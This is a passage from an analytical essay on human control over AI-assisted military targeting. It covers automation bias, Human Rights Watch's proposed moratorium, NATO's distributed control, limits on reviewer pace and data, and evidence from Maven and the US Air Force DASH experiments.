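Schwarz expects the damage to grow over the years, and fears a "de-skilling of moral faculties" among people who use such systems. She draws partly on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes the deliberative reasoning people need for hard or unfamiliar choices from the automatic reasoning they use for routine ones. Automatic reasoning is quick because people set doubt aside and ignore missing evidence. A new reviewer may study every file, but after several thousand sound recommendations, approving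 becomes routine and she stops looking for errors.

Practice also matters, because an officer who has never put together a target file herself has little basis for recognising a bad one. She can learn the software's weaknesses over time, but Schwarz points out that these systems depend on frequent updates, which make it hard for users to know how they will behave. If the officer learns in spring that the model has trouble with cranes, that may no longer be true by autumn.

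The moral part of the claim concerns what the officer pays attention to. Schwarz thinks killing should remain troubling and never become a choice between machine-generated recommendations. The officer may well think about whose washing is on the balconies when she has one truck to consider, but by the sixtieth file of the hour she may see only a casualty estimate in a column.

The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for automation bias, which experimenters have studied in aviation and other fields where time is short. Schwarz relies on philosophy, psychology and studies of other technology, and does not follow targeting officers through their careers. She also mentions post-traumatic stress among drone operators, which suggests that killing through a screen can trouble people deeply. Her argument could still hold for a reviewer with sixty files an hour, who sees each for a minute,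 whereas drone crews may watch one person for days. This suggests that the number of files matters more than the screen.

### The Human Rights Watch demands and the September 2026 hearing

In June 2026, informal exchanges on military AI took place in Geneva under a UN General Assembly resolution. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined the campaign Stop Killer Robots in urging governments there to adopt an immediate moratorium on using any AI, including generative models, "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also urged them to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force.

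The moratorium would last until states met several conditions. One is meaningful human control over speed and scale, which Human Rights Watch takes to mean that systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities. States would also have to ensure that life-and-death decisions are never automated in practice and always involve informed deliberation. They would have to stop using unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, and require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Governments removed those four properties from the Geneva text on autonomous weapons a few months later. Human Rights Watch also holds that, under the legal duty to verify targets, a force can't excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure it created.

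The demand about cognitive capacities follows most directly from the critics' argument, because it limits the pace without restricting which tools a force may use. The moratorium is harder to defend in full. Human Rights Watch writes that military uses of AI differ and call for distinct responses, yet the moratorium covers any AI system. It is unclear whether software that merges radar and radio records on one map is "the basis" for a decision. If it is, staffs would go back to printouts and unsearched images, and might miss civilians they would find today. Human Rights Watch could reply that the pause is temporary and that armed forces are testing these systems on the battlefield, against real people. This is a good reason to stop using a vision model whose error rate is unknown, but a weaker reason to stop using the mapping software.

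The critics made their case on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but no Pentagon official. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

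If the witnesses are right, the House bill has a serious gap. Axios reports that it would make any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the word "or", approval alone appears to be enough, even if it takes only a minute. To meet the witnesses' concern, Congress would have to address the time and information the approving person needs.

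### Lists that staffs prepared before AI

Defenders of the official view can reply that if relying on other people's analysis rules out making a decision, then the general of 1991 didn't make one, and hardly any commander ever has.

Schwarz answers that people know things about each other that they don't know about software. An operator who receives an order to kill has some idea of her commander's training, preferences and prejudices, so she can tell when to challenge him. The general could likewise know which of his analysts tended to exaggerate. This is true of small staffs, but in a targeting team of 2,000 most people are strangers. A force can also test a vision model on thousands of pictures, more than most analysts would agree to be tested on, and give the results to its reviewers. The reviewers may then know the model's faults better than those of their colleagues, but Schwarz's point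 holds if the results stay with the supplier or the procurement office.

Critics can also accept that a general who signed a list of two hundred buildings over breakfast didn't decide on each building either. On this view, the problem existed before AI, but AI makes it much more common, because software can produce more files every day than a general can read. A staff that needs four hours for each file can't easily do that.

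### AI, quotas and permissive rules

A related objection is that critics blame AI for the faults of the people who command it. The strike on the girls' school in Minab killed at least 157 people, most of them students, and public attention quickly turned to AI. But Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that later reporting suggests outdated intelligence was the likely cause. An old database can mislead a staff that uses no AI, as the Belgrade bombing showed.

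Marijan also recounts the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an air strike for which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That acknowledgement doesn't show that AI caused his death; investigators would also need to know what the software proposed and what people then checked.

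The objection is strongest for the officer's time and her power to refuse, because a commander can add reviewers, drop a quota and protect officers who say no without changing the software. A ban on AI would leave quotas in place. The officer's grounds for a decision and her alternatives depend more on the software, so even if quotas ended, she would still have a score that nobody can explain to her.

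Quotas and software also reinforce each other. An order to approve 1,000 targets a day makes little sense until software can nominate that many. Once it can, superiors see a queue, and the careful reviewer looks like its cause. Marijan's warning that judgment may become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective" fits this process, which can happen even if the software makes no mistakes.

### Quick decisions by experts

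A person can make a decision quickly. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge a satellite warning of five American missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to start with so few missiles.

Schwarz's own account allows for such cases. Following the researchers Richard Breton and Éloi Bossé, she holds that people can intervene meaningfully if the situation matches a pattern in their long-term memory. An officer who has studied launchers for years might see within seconds that the truck's axles are wrong. A fixed minimum of, say, five minutes would therefore be a poor test of whether somebody has decided, because the time needed depends on what the officer knows and on the file in front of her.

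But people acquire this kind of expertise through practice and feedback. A chess player usually finds out during the game that a move was bad. The officer in the launcher case never learned whether she had destroyed a launcher or a crane, because the pictures taken after the strike couldn't show which it was. She could approve ten thousand targets and become faster without becoming more accurate. A force that defends quick approvals as expert judgment should be able to show what feedback its officers received.

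### Which of the conditions can be measured

Time is the easiest condition to measure. A platform can log how long a file stayed open and whether anyone played the video, although an officer who knows about the log can leave a file open while doing something else. A force can also count how often officers choose an option that wasn't listed, and check whether each listed option was available.

The refusal rate is harder to interpret. If officers refuse one nomination in a thousand, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. It would help to know what happened to those who refused, for example whether they lost promotions.

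Logs contain little evidence of understanding, but examiners can test for it. They could stop an officer after an approval and ask what would have made the recommendation wrong. In an exercise, they could put a crane's arm under the tarpaulin and see whether her answer changes. Moral attention is the hardest to measure, because an officer can describe the families in the flats accurately without caring about them.

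Some of these checks need records that forces may not keep. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a Senate bill, the HALO Act of June 2026, that would make the Pentagon document its decision-making and target selection for review after an attack. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, so it might not apply to a platform that only nominates targets. Reviewers would also learn little about framing from such records unless they included the detections and options the software had discarded.

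Human Rights Watch's limit on speed and scale could also be expressed as a number. In an exercise, a force could plant false nominations in the queue and raise the pace until officers began to miss more of them. The highest pace they reached before then would be an upper limit for those officers, with that kind of file and that length of shift. The force would have to repeat the exercise after each major software update, because a new version may make mistakes that the officers haven't learned to spot.

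## The view that control lies in limits set before the recommendation arrives

According to a fourth view of human control, the choices people make before a recommendation arrives matter more than the approval at the end. People exercise control when they choose the aims, the permitted targets, the data and the pace, and the final approval completes that process. For example, a force that limits how many files its officers receive has shaped every strike before any file arrives.

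### A pilot who never sees his target

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post by Merel Ekelhof, then a legal researcher at VU University Amsterdam, describes a routine mission. The post doesn't state the ICRC's official position. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off he receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the collateral damage, the aim points and a recommended weapon. He flies to the area from which his satellite-guided bombs can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment to release them, and he presses the switch. He never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

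This pilot decides very little by the critics' conditions for a real decision. Yet few people would say humans had lost control of the mission, because intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander had examined the compound beforehand. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the targeting process, and that there is often no single ultimate decision. She asks how the military organisation ensures meaningful control over its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot has it.

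In NATO, some of those decisions come before the targeting cycle starts. Ekelhof (2018) explains in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, approves broad sets of targets and may restrict how the force operates. The commander turns this guidance into tasks, with limits on collateral damage, before staffs nominate particular targets. If a government hadn't approved attacks on vehicles in residential areas, the truck beside the flats would have stayed off the list whatever its score. Ekelhof, who spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, doesn't claim that the process always works. She quotes a US Air Force warning that staffs absorbed in daily detail can slide into "blind target servicing", unguided by strategy.

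Her account raises the question of how close to the attack a human decision has to be. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that in many situations forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided people decide when and how to use them and follow steps like NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report that other scholars insist on a person who takes a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

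The answer depends partly on how quickly the facts change. The compound was a fixed building, so what the staff learned about it in the afternoon was probably still true at night. But a truck can drive off, and a family can come home. A general decision to attack launchers also leaves open whether this truck is one. Early control therefore works best for fixed targets that people have examined individually.

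### Tracking and tracing

An organisation can involve hundreds of people in a strike and still ignore the facts that matter. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, propose two conditions that the people and machines together must meet. Like Schwarz, they build on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. They apply this to children near a target. A method tracks the children's presence if it would report them when they are there and wouldn't report them when they aren't. The force must then change its plans accordingly.

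They also give an example of failure from the Falklands War of 1982, in which a British defensive system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because it was French-made. The details are doubtful, since they name the system as the Goalkeeper gun, which the Royal Navy bought only after the war. But the example illustrates the condition well, because there is reason to hold fire only if an ally fired the missile, whoever made it.

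Applying tracking to the launcher case means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the flats had been empty, the video would have shown no washing, and the officer could have chosen the faster artillery. So the process did respond to the families, though only because an analyst noticed an old database entry and asked for the video. It responded less well to whether the truck was a launcher. If there had been a crane under the tarpaulin, the video would have looked much the same, and the score and the depot entry could have been the same too. Probably only the radio signals would have been missing. Although dozens of people and several programs took part in the strike, its sensitivity to the most important fact, whether the truck was a launcher, depended largely on those signals.

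The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators rather than the officer's own, so a limit that a parliament set years ago can count as human control. A system that tracks human reasons can still be bad, because the aims it responds to may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as necessary but not sufficient for an acceptable system.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. A driver who is too drunk to control the car when he hits someone is still responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot should find out before a flight whether the automatic collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do. If he doesn't check and the system later locks him into a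 collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. Designers must build systems that users can check.

The officer in the launcher case knows that she is responsible for the strike, but she may not know that 0.82 measures only similarity. An engineer at the supplier knows this, but may never have thought of himself as answerable for a strike on a truck in a yard. The condition fails if nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The force could fix this quite cheaply by training the officer in the model's known weaknesses, or by giving someone who tested the model a place on her staff and a duty to object.

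Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a difficulty for both conditions, which is that reasons often don't settle what to do. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either. The officer could be in a similar position. Bombing the truck now protects the port but damages the flats, while following it by drone spares the flats but risks another attack on the port. If the reasons support both options, they don't determine which one the software should recommend.

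Limits set in advance don't remove the problem, because both options may lie within them. A program that converts every reason into a score will still rank one first, and the officer may not realise that the choice was open. Kozlovski leaves solutions to later research. As a modest remedy, the software could present such options side by side and unranked, so that a person makes the choice knowingly.

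### Machines as part of the distribution

In Ekelhof's F-16 mission, control is spread mainly among people. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses "distributed agency" more broadly, to mean a capacity to decide and act that arises from people and machines working together. Bode criticises the assumption that a force can give machines the tasks they are good at and leave people's work unchanged. A person who used to search images and now only checks labels has a different job, and people are known to be poor at staying vigilant for long.

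Bode proposes that armed forces map their practices on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency and then decide where the machine's share is acceptable. She suggests that a large share may be less problematic in data processing than in target nomination. By this standard, Maven could merge radar and radio records on one map with little supervision, but its ranking of sixty-one nominations would need much more. The two tasks aren't fully separate, since a threshold on the map can determine which trucks anyone can nominate.

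Commanders also set a limit when they choose which work to give to AI. In *Beyond Targeting*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recommend considering AI for work other than targeting. Their two cases are resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They expect AI to make both faster and less labour-intensive while people keep their judgment. The main obstacle is that much of the data is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep.

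Their aim is efficiency, but the advice could also reduce risk, because somebody usually notices when shells arrive at the wrong battery, and the mistake seldom kills civilians. That benefit is limited, because planning air missions includes nominating targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want faster resupply because artillery that fires faster runs out of ammunition. If resupply catches up, shortages will no longer slow strikes, and reviewers will have more nominations to check.

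### Proposals to redesign oversight

In 2026 an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argued that Western forces cannot both keep their present model of oversight and use AI at full speed. It calls on them to redesign oversight rather than abandon it, and on allied governments to agree now, before fully integrating the systems, which judgments will stay human.

The essay draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether it should. The author imagines an enemy commander in a compound close to a site of great cultural significance. The strike would be lawful, and the commander is about to leave for an unknown place, but he is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks. The author argues that no algorithm can settle whether to strike him, because someone has to weigh values that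 have no common measure and accept responsibility for the result.

AI would still have a part in the new oversight. One program could act as a "live red team", searching for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation while the officer considers it. It might find that an ally objects to strikes in that province, or that a similar strike went wrong last year. This could take seconds, whereas a staff discussion takes an hour. But if the red team relied on the same database as the targeting software, it would miss the unlisted flats too. The secret talks probably wouldn't be in any database it could search, so a person who knew about them would have to be involved. The author admits that questioning the machine can use up the time it saves, and treats this as a problem for designers to solve.

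In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, distinguishes control through design and testing, through operation and through supervision, and argues that less human involvement in one requires more in another. He compares this to a father who takes two small children to the park. The father can trust his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to grab the neighbour's child by the hand. A force that has tested a vision model in hundreds of similar yards could likewise review its nominations more lightly. If the supplier replaces the model, the force would need to review nominations closely again until it has tested the new one.

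DiNapoli also points out that the American Directive 3000.09 exempts systems that are not weapons, so no public American policy specifically governs a program that nominates targets. The limits discussed below would therefore depend largely on internal orders, which a commander or minister can change without telling the public.

### Limits on targets and data

A commander can restrict the place, time and type of target. For example, she might allow the software to nominate only launchers and radars, only outside towns, and only for 48 hours unless she renews the permission. These limits prevent the staff from using a model in conditions unlike those in which the force tested it, and stop a permission for one battle from lasting into the next. Nominations within the limits lose no time, but everything else has to take the slower route. The truck's file could then have needed four hours instead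 of twenty minutes, and in four hours a real launcher could fire several times.

Software can check each nomination against lists of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, in about a second. This prevents attacks on those sites, but it wouldn't have protected the unlisted flats, so the screen should display "no entry found" rather than a green tick.

Expiry dates prevent errors from old data, such as the depot entry in the launcher case or the embassy's former address in Belgrade. An entry on a building's use could lapse after 90 days unless an analyst confirms it, while a truck's position might lapse after ten minutes. With 10,000 building entries, analysts would have to confirm about 111 a day. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 18 hours, which is enough work to need three people on eight-hour shifts. Confirming entries in advance needn't delay a strike, but a strike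 that relies on a lapsed entry has to wait. Entries that protect a site should not lapse in the same way, because a hospital would then lose its protection whenever the analysts fell behind.

A second independent source prevents mistakes caused by the weaknesses of the first. In the earlier example, the vision model flagged 18 of 20 launchers and about 100 other trucks. Suppose that radio receivers also pick up 90 per cent of launchers, but pick up similar signals near ordinary trucks only one-fiftieth as often. If the force requires both kinds of evidence, about 16 launchers and two other trucks remain, so it misses two more launchers but avoids almost a hundred false nominations. The second check takes anywhere from seconds, if the radio record already exists, to an hour or more, if a drone has to fly there.

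### Limits on pace and on the order of evidence

A cap on nominations per reviewer prevents approvals that nobody has had time to consider. At ten minutes a file, an officer can review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the 49th has to wait for a colleague or the next day. Of all the measures, this one slows a large campaign most directly, unless the force adds reviewers. The cap also gives the ranking software more influence when the software determines which 48 files the officer gets. A commander could reduce this influence by reserving a few places for files that the staff choose at random.

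The law of war may already require such a limit. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports on an expert panel in The Hague at which Neil Davison of the ICRC asked whether the law sets a "speed limit", since it demands human judgment. No treaty specifies a numerical limit.

Reviewers also reach more independent judgments if they see the evidence before the machine's classification. In the launcher case, an analyst would look at the image and video and write down what she thinks the truck is before the platform shows "missile launcher, 0.82". This guards against anchoring on the label, but it takes perhaps two or three minutes a file, so it is hard to combine with sixty files an hour. She also still has one hint, because she knows the software wouldn't have shown her a truck it had classified as harmless. A force could weaken that hint by mixing in ordinary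 trucks that the model had not flagged, but reviewing them would take more of her time.

At the panel, Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, a Dutch research institute, said that decision-support software could present the advantages and disadvantages of each available action instead of only the action with the highest score. The user can then be more critical, but only if the explanations are short enough to read in the time available. Another panellist, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales, said that developers are trying to make systems flag when changes in their surroundings may have made them less reliable. A reviewer could use these flags to decide which files deserve the most time, provided they don't appear so often that she ignores them.

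### Test cases and records

A force can plant a few false nominations in the daily queue, as well as in exercises, to see whether reviewers reject them. Airport security does this by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The method reveals when a reviewer has stopped checking, and it may keep her alert because a false nomination could appear at any time. Two planted files in a shift of 48 files would take up about 4 per cent of her time. The platform must block any order that results from a planted file, since a failure to do so could lead to a real attack.

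Estimating a reviewer's rate of missed errors takes time. If she sees ten planted files in a week and rejects them all, her true rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If thirty reviewers do equally well, the upper limit for the group falls to about 1 per cent, so the method can assess a headquarters much faster than a single officer. It measures only how often reviewers miss the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

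Audit records help a force avoid repeating a mistake, though they don't prevent the first one. The War on the Rocks essay cites the investigation of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. Investigators could do the same for a target nominated by software only if the force had kept the model's version, its settings and the data it used at the time. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* notes that the engineers' association IEEE recommends audit trails for automated weapons. Saving the data adds almost no time to a strike. Reading the records takes time later, and they are useless unless the force assigns people to do it.

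### The case that nobody foresaw

People who set limits in advance cannot foresee every case. The rules for the compound might cover the cultural site but not the ceasefire talks, because the talks began after the rules were written. DiNapoli reports that the ICRC is unsure whether human control during the development and deployment of an autonomous weapon can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks a target. The same doubt applies to decision support if the final approval has become a formality.

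One reply is that limits can determine which cases go to a person with more time, rather than settle the cases themselves. A commander could let officers quickly approve only targets that clearly fit a tested description, such as a radar on an isolated hill, and send everything else to a slower review. An unforeseen case would then get attention without anyone having to predict it, because its type has not been approved for quick decisions.

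This reply works if the unusual feature appears in the file. If someone had watched the video, the washing on the balconies would send the truck to the slower review. The secret talks would not trigger that review, because a file on the compound would look ordinary. For cases like that, a diplomat or policy adviser must know which strikes the staff are planning and be able to stop one at any time.

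### Whether anyone remains answerable

Spreading control among many people can leave nobody answerable. DiNapoli imagines that a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If several men in the area wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with those who gave the description. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with those who designed or tested the drone.

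His example has one clear cause at a time, but a mistaken strike in the launcher case could have several. An officer set the threshold at 0.80 after reasonable tests, a database manager kept the depot entry because nobody had reported a change, and an analyst accepted the label at the end of a long shift. Each contributed, and perhaps none did anything a court would punish.

Blame may then fall on the human in the loop, the person nearest to the attack, for a process she could hardly influence. Bode uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person blamed may also be unable to explain what went wrong. Kozlovski discusses a manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of biased software that he had good reason to trust. The manager can explain why he followed the advice but not why the software gave it,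 so he does little more than pass it on.

Supporters of early limits can answer that a force should make a named officer responsible for each limit. If the threshold is 0.80, that officer signs for the number and the tests behind it, and has to explain both after a mistake. The tracing condition requires much the same. Naming an officer ensures that investigators know whom to ask, though it doesn't guarantee that someone will be guilty, and it would be unfair if it did.

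### Limits under the pressure of war

Commanders may drop the measures as soon as the measures hinder operations. A commander who finds a cap of 48 files sensible in peacetime will want to suspend it on the first day of a war, when 500 files are waiting. He can do so without changing the software or the official statement that a human approves every strike.

The War on the Rocks article argues that commanders have every incentive to keep safeguards, because a mistake could end their careers and perhaps put them in prison. This is less convincing after Belgrade, because the reviewing committee recommended no charges. A commander may also fear a missile attack on his own troops more than an inquiry several years later.

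A better reply is that a force can make limits difficult to remove. A suspension of the cap could require a more senior officer's signature, end automatically after six hours and leave a record that outside investigators can read. The procedure takes a few minutes once, rather than a few minutes for each file. It also allows for real emergencies, such as missiles hitting the port every ten minutes, when a faster review of launchers may save more people than it endangers. But it can't protect the limits from a government that wants to remove them, so the view depends on institutions outside the headquarters.

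### Concessions to the other three views

Supporters of early limits agree with US officials that commanders have always relied on other people's work, and that the approving officer has legal duties she must carry out herself, whatever rules were set earlier. But they deny that naming her is enough to show who controls the strike. If a threshold kept a better target off her screen, they argue, whoever set it had part of the control.

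Supporters of this view also accept much of the argument for speed. They agree that a person needn't approve every step, and may add little when a well-tested system works within narrow limits. The War on the Rocks article says a good redesign will probably require more trust in the technology than governments now find comfortable, and that the limits could move as AI improves. But a force would have to earn that trust by testing the system on each kind of target, and an enemy's speed doesn't show that a model can tell a launcher from a crane.

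Supporters of early limits concede to the critics that an approval can be empty, and the cap on files is one way to meet the demand that systems stay within people's capacities. The two sides disagree about what an empty approval implies. The critics hold that if the officer spends one minute on the truck, nobody has decided to destroy it. Supporters of early limits would first ask what other people had decided, and whether the strike would have stopped if the facts had been different. If a rule had already sent every target near homes to a slower review, the families' protection would not have depended entirely on whether the officer had time to watch the video.

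## Whether AI is faster and more accurate than people at targeting

Those who argue for giving machines a larger part in targeting decisions assume that machines do the work at least as well as people. Officials and suppliers usually support this assumption with figures on speed and volume. But being better at targeting can mean at least four things: a staff gets through more targets in a day, a single decision takes less time, the software identifies objects more accurately, or fewer civilians die.

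A force can gain speed without accuracy, or accuracy without reducing civilian deaths. In the launcher case, the platform could prepare the truck's file in twenty minutes instead of four hours even if the truck were a crane rather than a launcher. The vision model could identify the launcher correctly, and the strike could still kill the families next to it. A force could also make fewer mistakes per target but kill more civilians because it attacks many more targets.

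### Throughput

The best-known figure comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that adopted Maven early. Its first test, in August 2020, went rather badly, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, but by 2022 its exercises had 20 people doing targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Their research centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory jointly analysed the corps's use of Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents the corps as a successful example of commercial technology in the armed forces.

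This comparison is loose because the 2,000 worked in a real invasion, against an enemy who moved and hid, while the 20 worked in exercises. Networks also improved a great deal between 2003 and 2022, and some of Maven's benefit comes from putting many feeds on one map, which doesn't require machine learning. The figure is good evidence that the new process needs far fewer people, but it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from AI, or whether the 20 chose targets as well as the 2,000.

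Language models seem to have increased the volume of targets again. Katrina Manson said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. These are figures for the platform's capacity, and Manson warns that people are becoming less able to cross-check the results.

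Palantir's Shyam Sankar makes a larger claim in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, one person supposedly did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 2.4 minutes per target. Sankar's baseline also varies. Six months of work by 50 to 100 people is 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks, but he has also described the old process as taking 50 people two weeks, which is 100 person-weeks. He may be describing different kinds of planning, but nobody outside the company can check either figure.

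The strike counts from Iran are firmer, though they mostly come from the US government. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 11,000 by the 32nd day, an average of about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. A July commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. The commentary links to a Reuters report from 20 March, only about three weeks into the war, so the origin of the total is unclear. Strike and target counts also measure different things, since a single target such as a large base may take several strikes.

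If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day and US forces struck fewer than 500 on most days, the software's speed probably did not limit the campaign. The supply of aircraft, missiles and targets worth hitting more likely limited it. Manson also points out that AI was not the only reason US forces could hit 1,000 targets in a day.

These numbers count targets whether or not they are correct. A decoy nominated three times counts as three targets, and a missile that hits an empty barracks adds one to the total. Suppose an old staff handled 100 targets a day and got five wrong, and a new one handles 1,000 and gets 30 wrong. The error rate has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent, but the number of wrong targets has risen sixfold. To keep it at five a day, the new staff would need an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the old staff's rate.

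### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The best public evidence on single decisions comes from three US Air Force experiments held in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams built planning tools, and officers compared the tools' results with those of human crews. The tools did not look for targets, so in the launcher case they would have helped choose between the jet and the artillery, with the truck's identity taken as given.

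Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that average decision time fell sevenfold in the first experiment, in June (*Air Force advances AI tools*). The Air Force said that the crews made no more mistakes with the tools than without them.

DASH-2 covered "match effectors", the choice of the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without machine help and had two weeks to build their tools. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the official results. The machines took less than ten seconds per recommendation and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

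That is roughly 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them all, far longer than the crews needed to write a few plans themselves. The extra options help only if software also sorts them, in which case the officer depends on the sorting.

Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the experiments, gave a less favourable account. He told reporters that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes while the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, but that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of choosing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.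 General Claude expected people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, though he thought developers could lower the error rate if they had more than two weeks to work.

His account is compatible with the official one, because the human plans had faults too. Henley reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. This suggests the tools can improve quickly. It also means that one software flaw had made at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid, and would have kept doing so until somebody found it.

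In the third experiment, in September, British, Canadian and American personnel had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a drifting warship. They took about 19 minutes per plan, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of their plans workable and tactically sound. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard, according to the Air Force release *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published on DVIDS.

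The comparison is between the best tool and the human plans as a whole. Choosing the best of several tools raises the score somewhat through luck alone. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and 80 per cent were sound in the long run, the highest-scoring tool would get about 91 per cent on average. Luck of that size can't explain a gap between 48 and 97 per cent, so the best tool almost certainly did better than these people at this task.

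Whether AI would outperform an experienced staff is less certain. The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to do that preparation as conditions change, and a comparison with human planners should include the time it takes.

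The simulation also left out much of the weather, which had caused errors in DASH-2. People added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. None of the tools was ready for operations. Writing such plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point.

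The Air Force continued the series with a larger experiment in May 2026. Ohlund said it again showed faster decisions, but analysis of the data was still under way in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

Time from detection to attack is harder to measure than planning time. Admiral Cooper wrote in March 2026 that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. That may be true of merging data, but it can't be true of a whole strike, because the missile's flight alone takes longer. Manson describes a case in Ukraine where US intelligence staff identified what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. That is fast, but it is a single success, with no comparable case of people working without the software.

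### How often the software identifies objects correctly

The public evidence on identification is older and less favourable. In December 2017, Maven's first models analysed video from a small drone over an undisclosed part of the Middle East. After a few days, they correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. A little more than a week and several updates later, accuracy had risen to about 80 per cent, according to a Defense One article reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017).

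Those were good conditions, but Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), puts the accuracy of the first generation of models below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent.

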